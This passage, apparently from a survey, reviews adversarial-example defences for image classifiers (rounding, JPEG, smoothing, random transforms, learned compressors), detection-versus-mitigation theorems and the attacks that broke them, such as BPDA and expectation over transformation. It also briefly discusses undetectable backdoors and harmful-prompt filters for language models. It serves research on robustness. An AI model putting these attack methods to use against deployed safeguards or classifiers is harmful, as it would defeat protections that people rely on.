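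Such crossings are common in photographs because their pixel values are spread out. Suppose the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the filter rounds them to eight levels, about 36 brightness steps apart. With a budget of 8 steps, an attacker who wants to raise a value can push it over a boundary about 22% of the time, and each crossing raises it by 36 steps. The average increase is 0.22 × 36, or about 8 steps, the same as without the filter. The earlier attack on the linear classifier would therefore have the same average effect. Changing the number of levels doesn't help, as long as the gap between levels is at least twice the budget, because fewer levels mean fewer crossings but larger jumps.

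Chen and colleagues therefore tried building a codebook from each dataset. In their example of one-pixel images, one class lies near 0.6 and the other near 1. A codebook of 0 and 1 sends both classes to 1, while a codebook of 0.6 and 1 keeps them apart. For real photographs, however, they found that accuracy conflicted with robustness. Keeping the picture recognisable takes many entries close together, which puts many pixels near a boundary between entries.

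Chen and colleagues tested rounding against an attacker who knows the filter and replaces the rounding step with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. Rounding to two levels greatly improved robustness on MNIST. It helped less on Fashion-MNIST, which has clothing pictures in the same format, and gave no substantial improvement on CIFAR-10, traffic signs or ImageNet. For CIFAR-10 with an ordinary network, the attacker's budget was only 2 brightness steps. The data-specific codebooks also performed poorly against this attack on CIFAR-10. But on MNIST, they could compute a guaranteed minimum accuracy against any attack within the budget.

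Chen and colleagues concluded that the benefit of a pixel discretisation filter depends on both the dataset and the model behind it. The dataset determines how many pixels can cross a boundary between discrete values, and the model determines whether those crossings change the label. If the model has little robustness of its own, discretisation is unlikely to help except on very simple data. They expect the same argument to apply to filters that replace whole patches of an image with codebook entries.

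### When a robust classifier is hard to find

In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) listed four possible reasons why every known classifier was vulnerable. There may be no robust classifier, finding one may take too much data or too much computation, or researchers may not have found the right algorithm yet.

They gave evidence against a severe shortage of data. Suppose that a finite set F of candidate classifiers contains, for each possible version of the task, one with robust error of at most δ. A learner with unlimited computing power can test every candidate under attack on the training images and keep the best. To reach a robust error of at most δ + δ′, with probability at least 2/3, it needs a number of images on the order of

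(δ + δ′) / δ′² × log |F|.

The number of images needed to guarantee robust learning grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. For the bell-shaped clouds of Schmidt and colleagues, there are effectively 2^d versions of the task, so about d images are enough, though the task requires only about √d. Together, the two results show that robustness can take more data than accuracy, but the extra amount need not be exponential.

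The search through all candidates can take exponentially long, though, and Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn constructed a task for which a large class of algorithms can do no better. Their theorem covers statistical query algorithms. These never look at individual training images, but ask for the average of some quantity over all images and labels, and receive the answer with a small error. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, fits this description. For any two distances M and ε, however large M and however small ε, there is a classification task with d-dimensional inputs such that:

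- an efficient algorithm can learn an accurate, non-robust classifier from a number of examples polynomial in d;
- a number of examples polynomial in d also contains enough information to learn a classifier that resists l2 perturbations of size M;
- every statistical query algorithm needs exponentially many queries to learn a classifier that resists perturbations of size ε, even if the error in each answer is exponentially small.

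The task hides two well-separated patterns in Gaussian noise, along a few randomly chosen directions. The patterns match the noise in so many of their averages that measuring averages reveals almost nothing about where the patterns lie. A classifier that knew the hidden directions would be robust.

An engineer can quickly train an accurate classifier f for this task, but no efficient statistical query method can then find a filter that makes f robust. The filter and f together would be a robust classifier, and the theorem rules out finding one with such a method.

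The theorem does not cover methods that compare individual examples, such as nearest-neighbour classification. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn believe the task is hard for those methods too, but could not prove it. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up, closed much of this gap by constructing a task that is hard for every efficient algorithm under a standard cryptographic assumption. A robust classifier for that task exists and tolerates perturbations about as large as the examples.

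Neither construction resembles photographs. People recognise objects despite small perturbations, which suggests that a robust classifier for images exists and can run quickly. This is weaker evidence that training on labelled pictures can find one, since evolution also shaped human vision. The theorems prove that computation can be the obstacle to robustness, but they don't show that it is for images.

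### Detecting attacked images instead of repairing them

A defender could reject suspicious images without trying to recover the correct label. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2022) proved that this is not much easier than recovering the label if computing time is unlimited.

In his definitions, a detector is a classifier that can reject an image instead of labeling it. It is robust at distance ε on a natural image x if it labels x correctly and, for every image within ε of x, either gives the correct label or rejects. Rejecting x itself counts as an error, so a detector that rejects everything is not robust.

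Given such a detector, Tramèr builds a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance ε/2. On an input x′, it works as follows:

1. Run the detector on x′. If the detector returns a label, return that label.
2. If the detector rejects, search all images within ε/2 of x′ for one that it accepts.
3. Return the label that the detector gives to that image, or a random label if the search finds nothing.

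Suppose an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to produce x′. If the detector accepts x′, it labels it correctly, because x′ lies within ε of x. If the detector rejects x′, the search will find an image that the detector accepts, because x is such an image and lies within ε/2 of x′. The search may find an image other than x, but that image is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so the detector's label for it is also correct.

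The search step is a filter, since it replaces a rejected image with a nearby accepted one. The accepted images serve the same purpose as the list of natural images in the earlier argument. Tramèr compares the construction to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many. For a neural network, however, finding a nearby accepted image, or showing that none exists, is generally intractable.

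A similar construction works in the other direction. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector by rejecting any input within ε/2 of an image the classifier labels differently. If an attacked image at distance ε from the original image x passes this test, the point halfway between them has the same label as both, so the label is correct. This detector is also inefficient, and its clean accuracy drops to the classifier's robust accuracy.

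Both constructions use an already trained model and need no more training images, so the data requirement that Schmidt and colleagues proved also applies to detectors, at twice the distance. The computational results of Bubeck and his co-authors do not carry over to detectors, because an efficient detector for their tasks would imply only an inefficient robust classifier, which they already know exists.

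Tramèr used the reduction to check the claims made for 14 published detectors. He estimated each detector's robust accuracy by subtracting its clean error and both kinds of detection error from 100%. For example, a detector that Raghuram and colleagues published in 2021 had 5% clean error on CIFAR-10, wrongly rejected up to 20% of natural images and missed up to 19% of attacked ones, at an l2 budget of 4. These figures imply that a slow classifier exists with at least 56% robust accuracy at a budget of 2, while the best classifier Tramèr knew of achieved 10%. Raghuram and colleagues also claimed robustness on MNIST at a budget larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class, where an attacker can substitute the other digit.

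In 12 of the 14 cases, the claim implied a classifier better than any then known, although none of the papers mentioned such a breakthrough. This does not prove the claims false, because unlimited computation might make robust classification easier. Tramèr doubts that it would. Adversarial training already fits the CIFAR-10 training images perfectly under attack but fails on new images, which suggests a lack of data. He attributes the claims to the fact that most of the papers tested only fixed attacks. Later attacks broke many of these detectors.

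Defences with a mathematical guarantee are a useful comparison because the guarantee prevents their robustness from being exaggerated. On CIFAR-10, a classifier guaranteed against perturbations of up to 4/255 had 39% robust accuracy, and a detector guaranteed up to 8/255 had 37%. The detector had similar accuracy at twice the perturbation size, which is consistent with the factor of two in the theorem.

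### Mitigation when inputs can be anything

Tramèr's reduction assumes that the attacker stays close to a natural image. In *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) removed that assumption and limited everyone's computing power instead. In their setting, the defender trains a model f and shows it to the attacker, who then sends any inputs they like. A defence by detection must flag the inputs when f gets too many of them wrong. A defence by mitigation may compute new answers, and must either get them right or flag the inputs. Neither may often flag natural inputs.

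For classification, a defender who can detect attacks can efficiently build a mitigation, and vice versa. To mitigate using a detector, the defender returns the answers of the model f along with the detector's flag. To detect using a mitigation, the defender compares the mitigation's answers with f's and flags the inputs if the two differ too much. The comparison works because each input has exactly one correct label, so if the mitigation's answer is correct, a different answer from f must be wrong.

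The equivalence avoids the computationally intensive search in Tramèr's construction, but only because a mitigating defence is still allowed to refuse to answer. A pipeline without a reject option needs a filter that recovers the label of every attacked image, and the equivalence does not provide one.

Comparing answers does not work when an input has many valid outputs, as in text generation, since two good answers can differ. Gluch and Goldwasser constructed a generative task in which mitigation is possible but detection is not. Each input has a level of difficulty, and a valid answer to an input of level k can be used as an input of level at least k + √k. Answering at high levels requires information that a model can get only from training examples. An attacker can feed the model's answers back to it until the inputs reach a level it cannot handle, which takes a couple of hundred rounds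 for a model trained on 10,000 examples.

Half of the inputs are encrypted in a way that allows computation without decryption, so a detector cannot identify the attacker's input as unusually difficult. A mitigating defence does not need to recognise the difficulty, because it draws some fresh examples, roughly the square root of the original number, and uses them to produce an answer at a higher level than the attacker could reach. The proof relies on a form of fully homomorphic encryption, short zero-knowledge proofs and unforgeable signatures. This separation between detection and mitigation does not carry over to image classification, where the two defences are equivalent.

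*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves, under cryptographic assumptions, that for some language models, any filter that runs much faster than the model fails to distinguish prompts that elicit harmful output from innocent ones.

### Whether the classifier's own weights must change

These theorems show that filtering is no easier than robust classification, but not that the weights of f must change. They limit what the filter and f can achieve together. The stock-image filter, for example, makes the pipeline robust even though f alone is as vulnerable to attack as before.

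A filter must map every image within the budget of x to an image that f labels correctly. Any interference from superposition remains in f, but it does no harm if the filter never outputs an image that triggers it. Weakening the perturbation is not enough. A filter that halved every l2 attack of size 0.5 would still leave the ordinary CIFAR-10 network of Ilyas and colleagues with only 4.5% robust accuracy. To protect such a network, a filter must remove nearly all the variation that the attacker controls.

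*Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, by Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), shows that a defender can sometimes get reliable answers from an untrustworthy model without examining its internals. The model may contain backdoors, which are faults that a malicious trainer plants so that secretly chosen inputs produce whatever output the trainer wants. Earlier cryptographic work had shown that some backdoors cannot be detected by any efficient method. Goldwasser and colleagues remove backdoors without detecting them, which they compare to washing one's hands without knowing whether they carry germs.

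One example is a program that adds and subtracts numbers modulo n but fails on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, a user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results. If the failures are independent, all three steps are correct about 61% of the time (0.85³). Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely. Someone who knows that the program fails on a particular x + y gains little, because the procedure never has to run the program on that sum directly.

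For machine learning, the method needs the true labels to have a similar structure, such as being close to a linear or low-degree polynomial function of the input. The defender queries the model at several random points, each distributed like an ordinary input, and combines the answers into a label for the input of interest. A separate method covers shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few input variables, when the labels are yes-or-no. These wrappers do more than a strict filter because they query the model many times, but the defender never needs to see or change the model's weights.

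Randomised smoothing, which averages the model's answers over small random changes to the input, would not give the same protection. It queries only points near the input, and whoever planted the backdoor can corrupt the model's answers throughout that neighbourhood without noticeably lowering its average accuracy. The method of Goldwasser and colleagues spreads its queries over the whole distribution, where the model is mostly right.

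Gluch and Goldwasser proved that detection and mitigation are equivalent for classification, in a setting where the defender trains the model honestly and has to flag bad inputs. The undetectable backdoors don't contradict this result because they are in a model that someone else supplied.

Whether this approach can protect image classifiers depends on how the true labels of different images are related. Goldwasser and colleagues show that no such method can work for every data distribution, so any such method must assume something about the task. For sums, the answer at one point can be computed from the answers at random other points. Nobody has found a comparable rule for photographs that would determine whether one picture shows a cat from the labels of several unrelated pictures.

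## Fixed filters: compression, smoothing and coarser pixel values

The first filters researchers tried in front of classifiers were standard image-processing tools, which apply the same rule to every picture and need no model of natural images. Each discards a kind of detail that people barely notice. Researchers hoped that the classifier could do without this detail and that most of an attacker's perturbation would lie in it.

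### What each filter discards

JPEG compression is the most familiar of these tools. Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2018), in *SHIELD*, describe its main steps:

1. Convert the red, green and blue values into one brightness channel and two colour channels.
2. Store the colour channels at a lower resolution, because people see fine colour differences poorly.
3. Cut each channel into blocks of 8 × 8 values and rewrite each block as a sum of wave patterns, from flat to finely striped.
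4. Divide the strength of each pattern by a number from a table and round the result to a whole number. The numbers are larger for fine patterns, so most of those round to zero.

Attackers do not try to preserve a picture's natural mix of coarse and fine patterns, so their perturbations tend to add fine ones, which step 4 should remove. SHIELD compresses each block at a quality chosen at random from 20, 40, 60 and 80 on JPEG's scale of 1 to 100. It also retrains four copies of the classifier, one on images compressed at each quality, and takes their majority vote, so it is more than a filter.

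Total-variation smoothing finds an image close to the input but with a smaller sum of differences between neighbouring pixels. Speckle adds many small differences to this sum. A sharp edge adds no more to it than a gradual slope of the same height does, so the filter can flatten speckle without blurring edges much. A median filter replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it, which removes isolated extreme pixels.

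Bit-depth reduction rounds pixel values to fewer levels. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, argued that image files have more brightness levels than recognition needs and that the extra levels only give an attacker more ways to alter the image. To keep i bits, their filter multiplies each value by 2ⁱ − 1, rounds the result, and divides by 2ⁱ − 1. One bit leaves only black and white, and three bits leave eight levels.

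Thermometer encoding goes further and replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones. With ten levels, the kth entry is 1 if the value exceeds k/10, so 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers, who included Goodfellow, wanted to stop many tiny pixel changes from adding up to a large change in the output, as they do in a linear classifier. The classifier has to be trained on the encoded images.

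### One pixel near a rounding boundary

One-bit rounding is pixel discretisation with only two values, 0 and 1. It erases changes that stay on one side of 0.5 and enlarges those that cross it. If an attacker can change each pixel by at most 8/255, or about 0.031, a pixel at 0.30 can rise only to 0.331, which still rounds to 0. A pixel at 0.48 can rise to 0.511, which rounds to 1 instead of 0, so the classifier receives a change about 32 times as large as the one the attacker made.

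If the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture were spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 193 would lie close enough to 0.5 for the attacker to flip. JPEG can amplify a perturbation in the same way. If its quantization table divides the strength of a wave pattern by 40, a perturbation that adds 15 to a pattern of strength 0 disappears, because 15/40 rounds to 0. But if the pattern already had strength 10, the perturbation raises it to 25. Since 25/40 rounds to 1, the decompressed picture contains the pattern at strength 40 rather than 0.

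A 2021 review, *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, warns that an inefficiently built filter of this kind "may enlarge the perturbation". Xu and his co-authors described an extreme case in which an attacker sets every pixel to either 0.49 or 0.51. The image looks plain grey to a person, but the one-bit filter rounds each pixel to black or white, which produces whatever picture the attacker chose. For this reason they did not propose rounding alone as a defence.

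### The original results

In the early tests, the attacker had full access to the classifier but no knowledge of the filter. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong label, so its entries in the table give the average perturbation size it needed instead of a fixed budget. The repeated fast gradient sign attack is close to PGD. The figures in the first three rows come from Xu and colleagues, and the rest come from Das and colleagues.

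| Filter | Data and attack | Accuracy under attack, without and with filter | Clean accuracy, without and with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding to 1 bit | MNIST, Carlini–Wagner, l-infinity 0.25 | 0%, 100% | 99.4%, 99.3% |
| Rounding to 4 bits | CIFAR-10, Carlini–Wagner, l2 0.29 | 0%, 84% | 94.8%, 93.1% |
| Median, 2 × 2 window | CIFAR-10, Carlini–Wagner, l2 0.29 | 0%, 87% | 94.8%, 89.3% |
| Total-variation smoothing | ImageNet, repeated fast gradient sign, 4/255 | 7.5%, 62.4% | 75.6%, 69.1% |
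| JPEG, quality 30 | ImageNet, repeated fast gradient sign, 4/255 | 7.5%, 62.5% | 75.6%, 70.1% |
| SHIELD | ImageNet, repeated fast gradient sign, 4/255 | 7.5%, 65.6% | 75.6%, 72.1% |

The filters failed against different attacks. One-bit rounding corrected none of the MNIST images from a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount, while a 3 × 3 median filter corrected about 60% of them. Xu and colleagues therefore combined several filters into a detector that rejects an image if the classifier's probabilities change too much after filtering. It caught 98% of successful adversarial examples on MNIST and about 85% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, while rejecting roughly 5% of natural images.

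Within months, He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked the same filters with full knowledge of them. To attack rounding, they ran an ordinary search for small perturbations and checked after every step whether the rounded image fooled the classifier. They restarted from many random points and kept the smallest perturbation that worked. To attack the median filter, they ran the search on the filter and classifier together.

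At the filter settings that Xu and his co-authors favoured, both attacks succeeded on all of the roughly 100 images tried per dataset. Rounding CIFAR-10 images to three bits raised the average l2 size of the perturbation from 0.214 to 0.945. If the perturbation were spread evenly across the image, each value would change by a little over four brightness steps instead of about one, which is still too little for people to see. The 2 × 2 median filter gave no protection, with an average of 0.205. On MNIST, a 5 × 5 median filter made the attack easier, cutting the average from 1.38 to 0.61. Warren He and colleagues found that the combined detector was not much stronger than rounding alone.

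### How a filter can hide the gradient

The search against rounding needed random restarts because rounding gives PGD no gradient to follow. A tiny change to a pixel at 0.48 leaves its rounded value at 0, so the gradient of the pipeline's loss with respect to that pixel is zero and PGD does not move it. The adversarial example still exists 0.02 away, where the pixel starts rounding to 1. Researchers call this gradient masking, meaning that the defence makes the gradients useless to an attack without removing the adversarial examples.

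Athalye and colleagues distinguished three causes:

- **Shattered gradients** come from steps such as rounding, whose gradient is zero or undefined, or from numerical errors that make the gradient wrong.
- **Stochastic gradients** come from random choices. The gradient for one random draw may point the wrong way for the next, which is why attackers average over many draws (EOT).
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** come from defences that feed their own output back in many times. The gradient is then a product of many factors. Fifty factors of 0.5 multiply to about 10⁻¹⁵, and fifty factors of 1.5 to more than 600 million.

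Repeated JPEG compression can make a model appear robust mainly by making the attacker's gradients less useful. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) compressed ImageNet pictures 50 times and attacked with PGD at 8/255, using a smooth version of JPEG to compute gradients. When they computed the gradient through all 50 rounds, accuracy was 67.9%, compared with 69.9% on clean images. When they computed it through a single round and used the resulting images against the same 50-round defence, accuracy fell to 7.1%.

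An evaluator can look for signs of masking by checking whether attacks behave as expected. A single-step attack should not beat a many-step attack, and an attacker who sees only the model's outputs should not beat one who sees its weights. Random guessing within the perturbation limit should not find adversarial examples that PGD misses. Raising the limit should make attacks more successful, and removing it should let them always succeed. Athalye and his co-authors caution that these checks may not catch every case of masking.

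### Backward pass differentiable approximation

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner introduced a general way around shattered gradients, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). For a filter g, a classifier f and the current image x, one step of the attack works as follows:

1. Run the real filter to get z = g(x).
2. Run the classifier on z and compute the loss.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to z, which is possible because f is an ordinary network.
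4. Use this gradient as if it were the gradient with respect to x.
5. Move x a small step in the direction that raises the loss, clip it to the budget around the original image, and return to step 1.

Step 4 is the approximation. It treats the filter as the identity function, which returns its input unchanged and has a slope of 1:

∇ₓ L(f(g(x)), y) ≈ ∇_z L(f(z), y), evaluated at z = g(x).

Suppose the loss rises when the classifier receives a larger value for the pixel at 0.48, and each step moves the pixel by 2/255. Ordinary PGD computes a gradient of zero and leaves the pixel unchanged. BPDA moves it to 0.488, then 0.496, then 0.504, and on the third step the classifier receives a 1 instead of a 0. BPDA also raises the pixel at 0.30, which neither helps nor hurts the attack.

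The method works if the filter's output is close to its input. A filter that rounds pixel values to eight levels is flat between jumps, but overall it rises at the same rate as the identity function and stays within about 0.07 of it. The identity's slope therefore gives the attacker roughly the right direction, even though it differs from the filter's true slope at nearly every point. A filter that inverted the picture, g(x) = 1 − x, would send this attack in exactly the wrong direction, and the attacker would have to use a stand-in with a slope of −1. A defender who wants to keep an existing classifier cannot make much use of this, because a classifier trained on ordinary photographs needs input that is close to an ordinary photograph.

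When the identity function is a poor match for the filter, the attacker can instead use any smooth function that resembles it. For thermometer encoding with l levels, the stand-in for entry k is min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1). This is zero until the pixel value x passes k/l and then rises steadily, whereas the real entry jumps to 1.

The attacker must still run the real filter on the forward pass. Using the stand-in for both the forward and backward passes made the attack many times less effective against thermometer encoding and useless against another defence, PixelDefend, presumably because the attack was then optimised against a different pipeline from the real one. BPDA also tends to need more steps than ordinary PGD because each gradient is slightly wrong.

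### Nine defences from one conference

To find out how common masking was, Athalye and his co-authors examined the nine papers accepted for the 2018 meeting of ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, that argued for white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. The new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly, always within the budget and attacker's knowledge that the original paper had assumed.

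In the table, a dash means that their main text gives no accuracy from the original evaluation. Budgets are l-infinity unless marked otherwise.

| Defence | Masking | Data and budget | Claimed accuracy | Remaining accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 50% | 0% |
| Five image transformations | Shattered, some also stochastic | ImageNet, normalised l2 0.01 | over 60% | 0% |
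| Local intrinsic dimensionality (a detector) | Shattered | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | – | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | – | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet, 0.031 | 32.8% of images first classified correctly | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | MNIST, l2 0.005 per pixel (root mean square) | – | 55% |
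| Adversarial training | None | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 45.8% | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None | CIFAR-10, 0.015 | 16% | 15% |

The thermometer encoding paper tested the defence with its own white-box attack, and raised the claimed accuracy under attack to 80% by adding adversarial training against that attack. The results already showed a trace of masking, because images built on a different, adversarially trained network reduced accuracy to 67%, and an attacker with full access should have done more damage than that. BPDA reduced accuracy to 30%, well below the 47% of adversarial training without the encoding, so the filter had made the defence worse. The network was trained only against the weaker attack and had not learned to resist a stronger one.

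The five transformations were cropping with rescaling, bit-depth reduction, JPEG compression, total-variation smoothing that first drops random pixels, and image quilting, which rebuilds a picture from small patches of clean ones. Using the identity function as a stand-in was enough to defeat bit-depth reduction and JPEG. Defeating smoothing and quilting required both BPDA and averaging over the random choices. The attack also made the model output the attacker's chosen label every time.

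PixelDefend and Defense-GAN replace the fixed rule with a generative model, a network trained to estimate how probable an image is or to produce natural-looking images. PixelDefend searches within the budget for the version of the picture to which its model assigns the highest probability. BPDA can attack this defense without computing a gradient through the search, a step that PixelDefend's designers had thought would make attacks too computationally demanding and prone to vanishing gradients. Putting PixelDefend in front of an adversarially trained classifier added no robustness.

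Defense-GAN was the only one of these filters that partly withstood attack. It replaces each picture with a close match from the images its generator can produce. Athalye and his co-authors found digits among those images that the classifier gets wrong. A perfect version of the filter would pass such digits on unchanged, leaving 0% accuracy. The real filter searches imperfectly and often returns a slightly different image, which made this attack fail. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded 45% of the time. The filter's success in the other 55% of cases therefore depends on errors in its search, and a version that searches more accurately might be easier to attack.

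The detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality, which measures how far an image lies from its neighbours, missed adversarial examples that the classifier mislabelled with high confidence, even when the attacker had not tailored them to evade the detector. Its designers had not intended it as a defence.

### SHIELD under a white-box attack

Das and his co-authors knew of BPDA and an earlier smooth approximation of JPEG, but thought SHIELD's random choice of compression quality for each block might make attacks that used them less effective. Several of them tested this with researchers at Intel in *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models* (Cornelius, Das and colleagues, 2019). To attack SHIELD, they replaced JPEG's rounding with the smooth approximation, replaced the majority vote with an average of the four networks' scores, and averaged over the four compression qualities.

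In a test on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, 20 steps of PGD at 16/255 left SHIELD with an accuracy of 1.7%. Each attack aimed for the label that SHIELD considered least likely, and SHIELD gave that label to 64.3% of the attacked pictures. Training its four networks from scratch, instead of adapting them from one parent, made their weights less alike and reduced that share to 48.9%, but accuracy was still only 2.2%.

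The budget was four times the 4/255 at which SHIELD had scored 65.6%, so the two results are not directly comparable. Plain JPEG, at least, also fails at small budgets. Räber and colleagues used 400 steps of PGD to reduce ImageNet accuracy with JPEG to 0.3% at 4/255 and 1.4% at 2/255.

While preparing the attack, Cornelius and colleagues noticed that their adversarial images fooled their own copy of SHIELD but not the published code. The published code cropped every picture to its centre before classifying it, a step meant for training that had been left on. The attack worked once the crop was removed. Further experiments showed that the crop had contributed significantly to SHIELD's originally reported robustness, because the attacks in the first paper were not designed to account for it.

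### Compression that invents realistic detail

Learned compressors have reopened the question. These are neural networks trained to encode a picture compactly and reconstruct it, and some of their designers also train them for realism. Distortion measures how far the reconstruction is from the original picture. Realism measures how closely the reconstructions as a group resemble natural images. Training then minimises

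rate + λ · distortion − β · realism,

where rate is the size of the compressed file. With a high β, a compressor that has discarded the exact texture of a tree's leaves fills in a plausible leaf texture instead of a blur.

Räber and his co-authors expected this to help in two ways. Ordinary compression leaves artefacts that the classifier never saw in training and handles badly, and realistic reconstructions avoid them. The invented detail may also cover up whatever remains of the perturbation. A compressor called CRDR let them test the idea, because the user can change its realism without retraining it. They placed it in front of an ordinary ResNet-50 and ran white-box PGD on 5,000 ImageNet pictures:

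| Steps of PGD | Low realism, 4/255 | High realism, 4/255 | Low realism, 8/255 | High realism, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 46.1% | 62.0% | 46.1% | 62.0% |
| 10 | 16.2% | 36.1% | 8.6% | 24.4% |
| 50 | 9.4% | 23.3% | 3.1% | 10.9% |
| 100 | 8.2% | 20.8% | 2.4% | 8.9% |
| 400 | 7.7% | 19.2% | 1.5% | 6.5% |

Some of the advantage of high realism comes from better clean accuracy. But after 400 steps at 4/255, the high-realism version also keeps a larger share of that accuracy, 31% against 17%, so realism seems to help in some other way too. Both versions get far fewer clean pictures right than the same classifier without a filter, which gets about 80% right.

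The tests also included four attacks tailored to the compressors. Two used BPDA, one with the identity and the other with a small network trained to imitate the compressor. The third maximized the distortion of the reconstruction without using the classifier, and the fourth took gradients from the same compressor at a different realism setting. At 4/255, none of these did much better against high-realism CRDR than ten steps of plain PGD. The best of them left 34.5% accuracy.

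The same tests showed that a different compressor, Hyperprior, was vulnerable, though it had seemed almost immune. It kept 78.8% accuracy under white-box PGD at 4/255, but an attacker who ignored it and attacked only the classifier reduced accuracy to 48.8%, which is a sign of gradient masking. PGD was equally effective when random noise replaced Hyperprior's gradient. BPDA with the imitation network reduced accuracy to 1.0%.

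Räber and his co-authors conclude that realism, not gradient masking, makes the compressors hard to attack. Their evidence partly supports this. Accuracy falls towards zero as the budget grows, and the loss is no more jagged at high realism than at low realism. But at both settings the loss is, by their measure, about six times as jagged as the bare classifier's, and they acknowledge that some masking remains. At 16/255, the attack using the imitation network beat plain PGD, reducing accuracy to 8.0% instead of 13.9%. The longer attacks matter more than the arguments for realism or masking, because increasing the number of steps from 10 to 400 removed nearly half of the accuracy at 4/255 and about three quarters at 8/255.

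It is unclear whether a later attack has broken high-realism CRDR outright. The paper suggests that a compressor with perfect realism would be an ideal defence, since it would turn every input back into a natural image. The Defense-GAN result gives reason to doubt this, because the classifier can still mislabel a realistic image.

CRDR also did not help classifiers that were already robust. Räber and his co-authors tested it on 11 leading models from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers. Without CRDR, these models kept 58% to 71% accuracy under PGD at 4/255. Adding it lowered every model's accuracy on both clean and attacked images, by about four to six percentage points at that budget. The researchers suggest that compression may discard the features that robust models rely on, or that the models may be overfitted to clean photographs and to the particular noise that PGD produces.

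## Random filters and attacks that average over the randomness

A filter that makes random choices for each image is harder to plan against than JPEG or rounding, because the attacker cannot know which version of the filter the image will pass through. A perturbation that works when the image is rotated by 10 degrees may fail at 40. The defender hopes that no single perturbation works for most versions.

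The simplest random filters resize, crop or rotate the picture. Random resizing and padding scales a 299 × 299 picture to a random size, then places it at a random position in a 331 × 331 frame and fills the rest with zeros. Random cropping cuts 30 patches of 90 × 90 pixels from the picture, classifies each one and takes a majority vote. Random rotation turns the picture by a random angle between −90 and 90 degrees.

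### Expectation over transformation

The standard attack on such filters came out of work on physical objects. A camera sees an object from changing angles and in changing light, and early adversarial images usually lost their effect after small changes of this kind. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, therefore searched for images that fool the classifier on average over a chosen collection T of transformations. This was the original form of expectation over transformation (EOT). It looks for the altered image x′ that maximises

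E[ log P(target label | t(x′)) ] − λ · E[ d(t(x′), t(x)) ],

where E is the average over transformations t drawn at random from T. The first term rewards a high probability for the attacker's chosen label. The second penalises the visible difference d between the altered and original images after both have gone through the same transformation, and λ sets the balance.

To attack a random filter, T becomes the filter's own random choices, and a fixed budget ε usually replaces the penalty. The gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients, so the attacker can draw m versions of the filter, t₁ to tₘ, and use

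∇ₓ E[ L(f(t(x)), y) ] ≈ (1/m) · Σ ∇ₓ L(f(tⱼ(x)), y).

Athalye and colleagues used this estimate in the 2018 case study to break random resizing and cropping.

In the original experiments, the researchers attacked 1,000 ImageNet pictures, each with a randomly chosen target label, and then randomly rescaled, rotated, shifted, brightened or darkened the results and added noise. On average, the classifier gave the target label in 96.4% of these altered views and the true label in 0.9%. For solid objects, they varied how a 3D model was rendered and searched for a surface texture that would produce the target label across the renderings. Across 200 combinations of object and target, the classifier gave the target label in 83.4% of views on average.

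They then added camera noise, lighting changes and printing errors to T, and printed two of the objects in colour. In 100 photographs of a toy turtle from many viewpoints, the classifier labelled it a rifle 82 times, another wrong object 16 times and a turtle twice. In 100 photographs of a baseball, it chose espresso 59 times and baseball 10 times. It had labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time. This is the clearest case of a robust attack, since nobody could compute in advance what the camera would record.

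An attack that must work under a wider range of transformations generally needs a larger perturbation. By one measure of colour difference, the 3D textures needed changes about a hundred times as large as the flat pictures did. A random filter can therefore force an attacker to use a larger perturbation, even if it does not prevent the attack.

### Why ordinary PGD is often enough

Researchers long assumed that attackers had to average over a random filter's choices to defeat it, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) tested this by repeating five earlier attacks without EOT, using a single random draw per step. The study kept each attack's budget the same and compared the total number of gradients computed with and without EOT.

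| Defence | Gradients with EOT | Success with EOT | Gradients without EOT | Success without EOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | 30,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 30,000 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | 5,000 | 100% | 500 | 100% |
| k-winners-take-all | 100,000 | 100% | 40,000 | 98.4% |
| Noise-based detector | 4,000 | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% |

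Only the first two defenses are random filters. Activation pruning randomly drops signals inside the network, and the detector adds noise to an image to see how the classifier's scores change. The k-winners-take-all network keeps only the strongest signals in each layer. It makes no random choices, but its gradients change so abruptly that earlier attackers averaged them anyway.

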